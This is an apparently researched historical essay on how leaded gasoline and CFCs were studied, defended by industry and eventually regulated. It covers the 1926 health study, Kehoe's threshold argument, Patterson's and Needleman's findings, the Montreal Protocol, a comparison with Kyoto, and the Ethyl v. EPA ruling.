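The committee had about seven months, so it looked for people who had already been using leaded gasoline for some time. It found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages still had stocks of it. Its report, the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), compares five groups of men. Doctors measured the lead in the men's faeces and counted their "stippled" red blood cells, whose speckled appearance can be a sign of lead absorption.

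| Group | Men | Exposure | Lead in faeces | Definite stippling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers, unleaded fuel | Low | 12% |
| B | 77 | Drivers, leaded fuel | Same as A | 12% |
| C | 21 | Garage and fuel workers, unleaded fuel | Slightly higher | Higher |
| D | 57 | Garage and fuel workers, leaded fuel | Higher again; 15% of men reached 0.3 mg per gram of ash | Higher again |
| E | 61 | Factory workers breathing lead dust | Over 80% of men exceeded 0.3 mg | Over 90% |

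It was a careful study for its time. The doctors who examined the men did not know which group they belonged to. Group E, made up of known lead workers, was included to check that the tests could detect the effects of lead. Within its limits, the study clearly showed that drivers using leaded fuel had absorbed no more lead than other drivers, and that garage workers had absorbed somewhat more but had no symptoms of poisoning. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the states regulated the fuel.

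The study was severely limited because every subject was an adult man and the median exposure was about two years. The committee also treated absorption without symptoms as a minor finding, although it thought the extra lead in Group D probably came from the fuel. Its few samples of garage dust also suggested lead from the fuel in Dayton, where sweepings contained roughly 1 to 2 milligrams of lead per gram in the garage without leaded fuel and 3 to 22 in the garage with it. The committee considered the dust data too incomplete to support a conclusion.

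Its members said most of this themselves. They wrote that they had studied few people for a short time, that widespread use of leaded gasoline might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character." They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

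According to Rosner and Markowitz, the publicly funded follow-up studies never happened. Kehoe explained in 1928 that since there was no sign of immediate danger, industry should pay for further studies instead of the public, under the Public Health Service's supervision. His own follow-up found no evidence of a hazard. Charles-Edward Winslow of Yale, one of the seven committee members, had also recommended an intensive search for less poisonous additives, but nobody acted on that either. Within a decade, about 80 per cent of American gasoline contained lead.

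### Kehoe's argument

For the next forty years, Kehoe was the leading authority on lead and health. He was a professor at the University of Cincinnati, the director of its Kettering Laboratory and the medical director of Ethyl, all at once. Kovarik reduces his position to four claims:

1. People absorb lead naturally.
2. The body has ways of coping with it.
3. Below a certain threshold, lead does no harm.
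4. The public's exposure is far below that threshold.

Kehoe also applied the standard of proof he had stated in 1925, which required critics to show actual harm before the company would give anything up.

Kehoe's defense of leaded gasoline had some basis. Rocks and soil contain lead, so people have always taken in some with their food and water, and many poisons have no noticeable effect in small doses. Kehoe believed that the body came to excrete about as much lead as it took in. By his figures, food and drink supplied about a third of a milligram a day, and breathing as little as a twentieth of that. If he was right, exhaust added only slightly to an amount the body could already handle.

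He also ran experiments to find the threshold. Volunteers ate or inhaled measured amounts of lead for months and sometimes years, while he looked for effects that a doctor could detect in a physical examination. This work led to limits of 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. The adult limit remained the standard for diagnosing lead poisoning until 1980. But a physical examination would not reveal that lead had slowed a child's learning, so a threshold found this way could not rule out such harm.

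The claim that lead was natural depended on comparisons, and the comparison groups were contaminated. At the 1925 conference, Kehoe had to explain why his control animals, which were supposed to be free of lead, had absorbed it. Ethyl had recalled thousands of small cans of concentrate from filling stations, and when the storerooms overflowed, some had gone into the room where he kept the animals. He had also found that people with no known exposure excreted as much lead as people who worked with tetraethyl lead, and he concluded that such amounts were unimportant.

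Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, whose research Ethyl had also funded, immediately objected. He had found lead in the stools of only 18 or 19 of 28 men believed to have been poisoned at Bayway, so he reasoned that it could hardly be common in healthy people. Later that year, government chemists in Washington tested ten of their own colleagues who had no known exposure and found a little lead in all 20 samples. More sensitive chemistry thus seemed to prove Kehoe right. Lead was in everybody, and it was easy to assume this was normal for the human body.

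A made-up example shows the error. Suppose a person in an unpolluted world would carry 1 unit of lead, a typical city dweller carries 100, and a garage worker carries 120. A researcher who compares the last two finds 20 percent more lead in the garage worker and no difference in health. The comparison doesn't show that both carry at least 100 times the natural amount, and if both are harmed, it won't reveal that either. In 1925 most of the background lead must have come from sources other than gasoline, since leaded fuel was only two years old. As the fuel's use spread, it raised the baseline Kehoe used to judge it.

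Few people were in a position to notice the harm, because the lead, oil and car industries paid for nearly all the research. An official of the Public Health Service later called it "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the work on a medical question. One exception was Randolph Byers, who reported in 1943 that 20 children with lead poisoning later had behaviour problems. According to Kovarik, industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue when he refused it, and the work did not continue.

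This arrangement could protect the product even if Kehoe falsified nothing. His rule required proof of harm, proof required research, and the companies paying for the research would lose money if it found harm. In a letter to the Bureau of Mines, Henderson had proposed the opposite rule, that nobody should introduce a substance like tetraethyl lead for general use until it was proved harmless. Henderson's rule also had a flaw, because nobody can strictly prove that something is harmless, but it would at least have made the companies responsible for the missing experiments.

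### How dating the Earth exposed the error

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to know the age of the solar system. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so a chemist can calculate the age of a meteorite from the lead in it. The calculation requires exact measurements of tiny amounts, and Patterson found that lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair was getting into his samples. He had to develop much stricter methods of keeping a laboratory clean than other lead researchers used.

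Using those methods, Patterson found that earlier researchers had mistaken the typical modern lead level for the natural background, partly because lead from their own surroundings had contaminated their samples. In a 1965 paper in the *Archives of Environmental Health*, he claimed that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead and that ordinary people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult." He dismissed Kehoe's threshold as an opinion with no evidence behind it.

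If Patterson was right, Kehoe's first claim was false in the sense that mattered. People do absorb some lead naturally, but that isn't evidence that their bodies can cope with hundreds of times more. Kehoe's control groups would also have been exposed to lead, only slightly less than the people they were compared with.

Kehoe, one of the journal's reviewers, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could face the argument and demolish it. In June 1966 both men testified before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee. Kehoe said his research had shown definitively that leaded gasoline was not a public health problem. Patterson accused health agencies of violating their duty by working with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. He lost research funding over his stand, and oil-industry members of a Caltech board pressed his dean to dismiss him.

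With money from elsewhere, Patterson went on to study Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment. Both accumulate in layers, so the deeper ones preserve a record of lead levels before industry. The upper layers contained far more lead, which supported his claim without relying on measurements of people. But this evidence was about exposure, so someone could accept all of it and still believe, as Kehoe did, that the modern level did no harm.

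### Lead in children's teeth

To answer that, researchers needed to study children who did not seem ill and find out how much lead they had absorbed over several years. Blood tests were a poor guide to past exposure, so Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, used baby teeth, which take up lead along with calcium as they grow and keep it.

In the 1970s Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 primary school children, and published their main results in 1979. Poor children tend to live near heavy traffic and in old houses with lead paint, and poverty can lower school results by itself, so the researchers adjusted for social class and other factors. Kovarik reports that every measure of school performance still fell as the lead in the teeth rose, and that children with more lead had lower IQs. No such adjustment is perfect, so it was important that researchers in other countries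 later found the same pattern.

In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Science advisers to the EPA dismissed the charge, and the agency endorsed the study. In 1991, at the suggestion of a law firm representing Ethyl, he faced a second inquiry through the National Institutes of Health. That inquiry also upheld his methods and conclusions. Needleman asked afterwards what such treatment would do to younger scientists with less secure jobs. Meanwhile the official threshold for lead poisoning in children fell from Kehoe's 60 micrograms per decilitre to 40 in the early 1970s, 25 in 1985 and about 10 in the early 1990s.

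### Obstruction or ignorance?

In 1925 nobody could have measured what Needleman later measured. The natural level of lead was also unknown, because finding it required a kind of laboratory that did not yet exist. As far as anyone can tell, the seven committee members worked in good faith, and most public health experts at the time agreed with them that a ban would need stronger evidence. Rosner and Markowitz, who criticize the companies harshly, concede this.

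Other gaps in knowledge were easier to fill, including one of the most important, the amount of lead in street air. Henderson gave the 1925 conference a rough calculation, which assumed the worst case, that all the lead left the engine. A person breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours. In a busy street about one part in 10,000 of that was carbon monoxide, and he estimated that exhaust carried a little over a milligram of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. A person would therefore breathe in about half a milligram of lead a day. One authority of the time thought a full milligram a day would almost certainly poison a person.

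Reid Hunt of Harvard, a member of the committee, used data from Ethyl's laboratory to reach a far lower figure. The company had been unable to find 70 per cent of the fuel's lead in the exhaust, and concluded that it must have stayed in the engine. About half of the rest was in the crankcase oil, which left only 15 per cent to reach the street. But an engine cannot go on storing lead for years, and Midgley had added bromine compounds to the fuel so that the lead would leave through the tailpipe. The committee's investigators had equipment that could collect lead from the air of a garage, and they could have used it to measure lead in street air. When independent researchers finally did so in the 1960s, they found much more lead than Hunt had estimated.

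In 1926, the only way to learn the effects of long exposure was to wait. The committee said so and asked for follow-up studies. If the government had examined the same garage workers every few years, along with some children, it could well have noticed that people were absorbing more lead as more cars burned it, which was the trend that had worried the committee. It probably would not have discovered the loss of IQ by 1940.

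Some of the fuel's defenders also knew more than they admitted. Nine days before the conference, Flinn wrote that he was "convinced that there is some hazard" and asked for his remarks to stay confidential. Emery Hayhurst, a respected expert at Ohio's health department, advised the Workers' Health Bureau while he was a paid consultant to Ethyl, and secretly passed the bureau's criticisms to the government. The *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial he had prepared, which vouched for the "complete safety" of the fuel as far as public health was concerned.

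Ignorance therefore explains the 1926 decision fairly well, but it does not explain the following decades well, because the companies controlled the research that might have ended that ignorance. In an April 1925 speech, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson had predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel before the public and the government noticed.

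The EPA issued its first limits on lead in gasoline in 1973 without waiting for the proof that Kehoe had asked for, which came six years later when Needleman published his main results. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009), two of the officials who drafted the limits, list the importance of advice from independent scientists among the main lessons of that work.

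## Why did governments and companies agree to give up CFCs?

In 1975 DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment." Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier, but Ethyl never acted on it. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would give up CFCs, after shoppers, regulators and a treaty had greatly reduced what the company stood to lose.

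### Shoppers and the spray-can ban

American shoppers acted before their government did. After newspapers and television reported Molina and Rowland's warning, people cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. He thinks they responded so strongly because skin cancer is easy to imagine and spray cans are easy to give up. *Lessons from Ozone* argues that consumers' choices had little to do with the outcome, but companies clearly noticed them. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large firms followed. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) estimate that this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

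DuPont still fought regulation. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative," and a spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont and other manufacturers paid for $3 million to $5 million of university research and argued that regulators could safely wait two or three years for the results. They acted much like the lead industry had, except that the CFC makers never paid for most of the research on their product.

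In 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger the public. This standard was much easier to meet than the proof of actual harm Kehoe had insisted on. The following year the EPA used another law to ban CFCs from all but essential spray cans, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent.

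The ban left American manufacturers with more factories than they needed. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to offer its big customers large discounts. European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and the American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market.

### The stall

Most European governments thought the evidence was too weak to justify a ban, and their voters had little interest in the issue. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was one of the largest CFC producers, and its exports earned the country foreign currency. The British government and others in Europe settled for voluntary codes.

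The United States then lost interest too. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its rules beyond spray cans and eventually banning CFCs altogether. DuPont helped set up a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the plan, but the plan was losing support anyway. Ronald Reagan, elected that November, wanted less regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. In 1982 some American delegates to international talks said that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew now.

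DuPont also stopped funding its search for substitutes. By the late 1970s its chemists had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." This argument was convenient for DuPont, but it was true, because no customer would pay several times as much for a refrigerant while CFCs were legal. One company therefore could not create a market for substitutes by itself.

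In 1983 the American government began to support an international ban on CFC spray cans. American companies had already given them up, so the proposal cost the United States almost nothing. European governments refused, and some of their officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering" for warning that ozone might suddenly collapse.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. It committed its members to take "appropriate measures" against damage to the ozone layer but set no limit on any chemical. It was useful because governments could later add a protocol that did set limits. Farman and his colleagues reported the ozone hole less than two months after governments adopted the convention.

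### How DuPont and Washington changed course

Scientists did not yet agree on what had caused the ozone hole, but this mattered less politically than one might expect, because the hole alarmed people more than a forecast ozone decline of a few per cent had.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence on CFCs for the company. Sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost spray-can sales, and DuPont expected them to keep growing. When Steed and McFarland put that growth into standard models of the atmosphere, nearly every scenario produced a significant loss of ozone. They advised limiting production to its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont endorsed an international limit.

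The limit was modest, but Maxwell and Briscoe consider this the decisive moment in the controversy. Demand was growing, so a cap on supply would push customers towards substitutes. Industry representatives also conceded that they could develop these within about five years, which made it much harder to argue that a phase-out was impossible.

American negotiators first asked for cuts of 95 per cent. The European Community wanted a freeze at most, and so did part of Reagan's cabinet. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers, documents the dispute. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opponents, who questioned the science and rejected any cut beyond 20 per cent. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and the EPA wanted 50 per cent. The State Department warned that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the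 EPA to restrict American companies alone. A treaty would bind their foreign competitors too.

The president's Council of Economic Advisers was at first sceptical of regulation but backed the treaty in May 1987. Moore (1987) presented the council's figures in a memo, *Ozone Background Paper*. He used the EPA's forecast that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer in the United States, among people then alive or born by 2075. He valued these lives at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. Moore thought the benefit of this further cut also justified its cost, though by a much smaller margin.

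On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported. Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited Shultz. The National Security Archive adds that the economists' figures must have mattered, and that the Iran-Contra scandal was weakening conservatives in the administration that month. Reagan had also had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987.

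EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) later gave a fuller set of estimates. They cover costs up to 2075 and benefits to Americans born before then, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 |
| Montreal Protocol as agreed in 1987 | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from avoided skin cancer deaths, so the totals depend heavily on how one values a life and how much less one counts deaths far in the future. The EPA used $3 million per life and discounted future benefits by 2 per cent a year. At 6 per cent, the benefits were still about 12 times the costs. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a critique from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Ben Lieberman argues that the treaty's supporters exaggerated the threat and that the costs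 were substantial. For the United States, however, even a hundredth of the benefits the EPA estimated would have exceeded its estimate of the costs.

The EPA's estimate that a freeze would have brought more than nine-tenths of the benefit seems to favour the European position, but the analysis left out the latest evidence that ozone was disappearing faster than the models had predicted. A freeze would also have let chlorine keep accumulating, because CFCs stay in the air for a long time. EPA officials said at the time that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop the build-up.

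### What the Montreal Protocol required

More than sixty countries took part in the final negotiations in September 1987. The 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the American opening demand and the European freeze. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed on 16 September. By July 1988, 37 countries had signed but only two had ratified. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989. Ratification did not become universal until 2009, although popular accounts often give the impression that the whole world signed in 1987. Andorra joined in January 2009, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, and Timor-Leste became the last country to join that September.

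The first version did not ban anything. It required members to:

- freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989;
- cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993;
- cut it to 50 per cent from July 1998;
- freeze their use of the bromine-containing halons from about 1992.

Developing countries got more time. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years before they had to start cutting. In London in 1990, rich countries also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to help pay for the switch. By 2023 it had paid out more than $4 billion.

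Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. Later, they would also stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries.

The rest of the treaty's design let members tighten the limits as knowledge improved. They had to review the limits regularly on expert advice, and in October 1988 a working group in The Hague set up four panels to assess the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. OECD analysts count this close link between expert advice and the rules among the treaty's main innovations.

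Governments that have joined the treaty can speed up cuts to a listed chemical through an adjustment. They try to agree by consensus, but can pass an adjustment by a qualified majority if that fails. It then binds every member automatically, including any that voted against it, without new approval from national parliaments. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

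Governments soon used this power. In London in 1990, three years after Hodel's side lost the argument over a 50 per cent cut, they replaced that cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Because governments could strengthen the treaty later, negotiators in 1987 could accept a weak agreement without being stuck with it.

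### Why did it pay to join?

Any country benefits when others stop releasing CFCs, whether or not it stops too, so it has a reason to let the others bear the cost.

A made-up example shows how trade limits change the choice. Suppose it costs a country 3 units to give up CFCs, while its own cut gives it only 1 unit of ozone protection. If most other countries cut their use, it gains 10 units regardless of what it does. Suppose also that under trade limits, a country loses 5 units if it is cut off from most of the world market for CFCs and products containing them. Its total gain or loss is then:

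| The country's choice | Few others join | Most others join |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out, no trade limits | 0 | 10 |
| Join, no trade limits | −2 | 8 |
| Stay out, with trade limits | 0 | 5 |
| Join, with trade limits | −7 | 8 |

Without trade limits, the country is 2 units better off staying out than joining, whatever the others do. With trade limits, it is 3 units better off joining if most others have joined. If only a few have, trade limits make joining even less attractive, because a member would have to stop trading with the many countries that haven't joined.

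A treaty of this kind therefore needs a large membership from the start. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. So no country had to cut off trade with non-members until countries that made up most of the market had joined.

The Multilateral Fund also changes the figures. If it pays the whole 3 units, a country that joins after most others gets 11 units, compared with 10 for staying out, even without trade limits. *Lessons from Ozone* argues that the fund did more than any other part of the treaty to bring in poorer countries. This fits the fact that China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay. But by then both countries also faced trade limits, so their decisions don't show whether the money or the limits mattered more.

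According to *Humanity healed the ozone hole* (Bagenstose, 2022), members that miss their targets first get help, which may include more money or technical advice. If they still fall short, they risk losing aid and facing import bans. The treaty also allows members to suspend a country, but they have never done so. This could mean that the threat works, or that few governments were ever tempted to cheat.

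### Profit, evidence or regulation?

On 4 March 1988, nearly six months after the treaty was signed, Heckert wrote to American senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." In the same letter, quoted in the Greenpeace report *Du Pont*, he repeated the promise of 1975. Twenty days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, the international group that found the winter losses at northern stations, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by as much as 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended cutting production, and DuPont's senior managers accepted within a week. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, later told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's effect on the company's finances during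 that week.

Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that science was the main reason. They think DuPont had in effect chosen to leave the business in 1986, so it had little left to decide in 1988. Ordinary CFCs earned little, and the company expected to sell substitutes for five to ten times the price. The substitutes were difficult to make, which would keep smaller competitors out. Buyers would not object much, because the gas was only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. A DuPont manager, Michael Parr, later described the chemical business to MIT Sloan Management Review as one "where you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

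The EPA's figures give this view some support. The agency estimated that if it divided a shrinking CFC quota among the existing producers, prices would rise and customers would pay those producers an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000. But the same profits could have tempted producers to delay the substitutes and sell scarce CFCs for longer. In 1990 Congress taxed away part of the windfall.

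Profit explains why DuPont could afford to change its mind, but not why it did so when it did. A worldwide ban would have created the same market for substitutes in 1980, when the company was lobbying against restrictions and cutting its research. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress on substitutes by 1986 as limited, although European producers suspected it had secretly made a breakthrough.

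By 1986, regulation had become more likely. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American rules were coming unless industry acted first. DuPont had already seen its European competitors gain from a ban that applied only in the United States. To prevent a repeat, the company wanted a treaty with international limits and insisted that European producers gain no advantage from them. The scientific evidence was still important, because the ozone hole and the forecasts of the time had made regulation likely. DuPont's own scientists took those forecasts seriously.

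DuPont's 1988 announcement that it would stop making CFCs fits the same pattern. The panel's findings had made faster cuts almost certain. One DuPont vice-president expected other producers to quit publicly if DuPont did not, and wanted the company to go first and get most of the credit. Mike Harris of ICI was unimpressed, because it had long been clear to him that CFCs would eventually disappear.

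DuPont still did not always want to move quickly. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption," according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. By 1991, with its substitutes closer to market, its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. The United States then set a deadline of the end of 1995, half a year before the one DuPont had warned about.

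DuPont's plans for substitutes did not entirely work out either. The most profitable part of its remaining CFC business was selling a CFC that electronics companies used to clean circuit boards. DuPont had warned of disruption, but these customers managed without DuPont more easily than the company had expected. Instead of waiting for a replacement chemical, they switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to do without cleaning. DuPont had also hoped that HCFCs, which still destroy some ozone, would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand, but Congress restricted them.

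### Why did Kyoto turn out differently?

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. It resembled the Montreal Protocol in several ways, but the United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising.

Sunstein argues that governments follow what they take to be their national interest. The EPA estimated that the cuts agreed in Montreal would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times what it spent on them, even if no other country joined. These benefits would have come mostly from delaying damage to the ozone layer. According to the forecasts Sunstein cites, American action alone would have reduced the ozone loss expected by 2050 from 15.7 to 10.4 per cent, but the loss expected by 2100 only from 50 to 49 per cent. The United States therefore had reason to act alone, and even more reason to persuade other countries to join.

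Kyoto looked like a bad bargain by comparison. In an influential study that Sunstein cites, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that it would most likely cost the United States $325 billion. They put the worldwide cost lower, at $217 billion, because Russia and eastern Europe would make money by selling emission permits. Sunstein reports that in leading studies the projected American benefits were far smaller than the costs, partly because developing countries had no limits. The Senate, which had voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone in 1987, voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

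Sunstein claims only that these estimates of climate costs influenced decisions, not that they were right. The lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, objects that Sunstein plays down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein's account is stronger for ozone, where papers from Reagan's White House show officials using the figures. Most senators who opposed Kyoto probably had only a general impression that it would be expensive.

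The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty must give countries a reason both to join and to keep their promises. Kyoto had no trade limits against countries that stayed out and no strong penalty for members that missed their targets. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. He told Inside Climate News in 2021 that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute."

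Sunstein and Barrett agree on much of this, but their explanations fit different countries. Sunstein's fits the United States, which would have gained from acting alone. It also fits the many countries that cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required, although some of them may have done so because they expected the treaty. Barrett's better fits countries that expected little benefit. Ozone loss raises the risk of skin cancer mainly for people with light skin, so many poorer countries had less reason to pay for costlier refrigerants, and the trade limits and the fund mattered more to them.

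The structure of the industry also made CFCs easier to give up than fossil fuels. Solomon told Drollette that perhaps 15 companies in the world made CFCs, and that the gases accounted for only 2 per cent of DuPont's business even at their peak. Chemical companies could also expect to make the replacements, but she said a coal company that owns a mountain full of coal is not going to build solar panels. CFCs went into a limited range of products, whereas almost every industry uses fossil fuels.

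That difference also limits how far a climate agreement can copy the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions. Members of the protocol could stop trading CFCs with outsiders at little cost. Nearly all goods take energy to make, so a similar rule for carbon dioxide would disrupt much of world trade, and Barrett doubts that other countries would believe the threat or accept it as legitimate. He recommends separate but linked agreements for individual greenhouse gases instead. Governments did something similar with the protocol's 2016 amendment on HFCs, which relies on the existing fund to help poorer countries replace them.

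## What finally ended leaded gasoline?

In the United States, the first large cuts in leaded gasoline came from a law about smog, and no treaty ended its use there or elsewhere. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut the carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in new cars' exhaust by 90 per cent for the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same percentage for the 1976 model year. To meet these limits, car makers chose the catalytic converter, which does not work with leaded fuel.

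### The catalytic converter

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe with a large inner surface covered with a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal. Carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen on the hot metal to form carbon dioxide and water. Later models also break down nitrogen oxides. The reactions don't use up the metal, so it can work for years as long as the gases can reach it. Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999) explains that lead in the exhaust coats the metal, and the gases then pass through unchanged. The engineer Eugene Houdry had built converters in the 1950s, but leaded fuel ruined them in cars. According to the magazine Distillations, he turned to indoor forklifts and factory chimneys instead.

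In January 1973 the EPA ordered filling stations that sold at least 200,000 gallons a year to offer an unleaded grade by July 1974. Oil companies sued and mostly lost. In *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974), Judge Wright wrote that refining gasoline without lead was "neither difficult nor very expensive." The companies' main problem was that years of leaded fuel had left lead in their pipes and tanks, which they would have to clean or replace.

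General Motors, which had introduced leaded gasoline, now helped get rid of it. Its president, Ed Cole, pressed the oil industry to produce unleaded fuel for the mass market. The company had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer earned anything from the additive, and it needed the converter to sell cars.

This outcome was less certain than it looks. In April 1973 the EPA postponed the 1975 emission limits and set weaker ones, which it thought most cars outside California could meet without a converter. Ford's president told a Senate subcommittee that he had hoped to confine converters to California but would need them on some cars elsewhere. General Motors expected to fit them to most of its cars, perhaps all, because tests suggested they did not reduce fuel economy. If another technology had allowed cars burning leaded fuel to meet the limits, drivers would have had little reason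 to buy unleaded.

Most of the decline appears to have been a by-product of smog policy, which took effect as new cars replaced old ones. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that the EPA postponed its separate, health-based limits on lead from refineries from 1975 to October 1979, so most of the decline before then must have come from the turnover of cars. Between 1979 and 1988, the limits accounted for about 36 per cent of the fall in gasoline lead, or more than half a million tons, so turnover still contributed more. But the limits sped up the decline, and by 1981 lead use had fallen to a level that turnover alone would not have reached until about 1987.

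### The health rule of 1973

The 1970 law also let the EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." The agency gave much of the work on lead to Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who had recently finished their training, because nobody else was available. Bridbord and Hanson recall that a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job. An industry delegation told the head of the EPA that people needed lead in their diet for healthy growth.

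Other parts of the government opposed the rule too. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. Many experts on lead poisoning worried that the rule would draw money and attention away from peeling lead paint, which caused the most severe cases in children. Others thought the converter made a health rule unnecessary. Bridbord and Hanson answered that old cars would stay on the road for years, and that the rule would be insurance against a new engine that met the smog limits on leaded fuel.

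The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on a formula that linked lead in the air to lead in the blood. After independent scientists criticised the formula, the agency dropped it and instead emphasised in its revised proposal that children swallowed dust and dirt containing lead from exhaust. The EPA also decided not to rely on Clair Patterson's work, although it thought he was probably right. His findings were hard to convert into a limit per gallon, and the industry had attacked them so heavily that the agency feared losing the whole rule if a judge rejected them.

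The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then went to court to force a decision, and in October 1973 the judges gave the EPA 30 days to make one. The final rule reduced the permitted average lead content in steps, from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.5 grams about four years later. EPA (1973) expected this to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent at a cost of less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. Critics had warned that as many as 50 refineries might close. Bridbord and Hanson know of one small, old refinery whose owners blamed the rule for its closure.

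### Ethyl Corporation v. EPA

Ethyl, DuPont, two other manufacturers and a refiners' association asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. DuPont was fighting limits on lead in the same year it made its promise about CFCs. A three-judge panel sided with the companies, two to one. All nine judges of the court then heard the case again and in March 1976 upheld the rule, five to four. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

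The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, much like the proof Robert Kehoe had demanded since 1925. Judge Wright, who had also written the converter ruling, replied in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. Danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so a smaller chance of a worse harm can also justify a rule. He wrote that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." Proof of lead's effects would be slow because the harm might take a lifetime to appear, everyone was already exposed, and researchers could not ethically poison people to get answers sooner.

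Ethyl also argued that the EPA had to show that lead from gasoline was dangerous by itself. Wright gave an example in which air and food each add 30 micrograms to a person's blood lead level. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. On Ethyl's reading, the EPA could not act against either source. Wright compared Ethyl's argument to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen.

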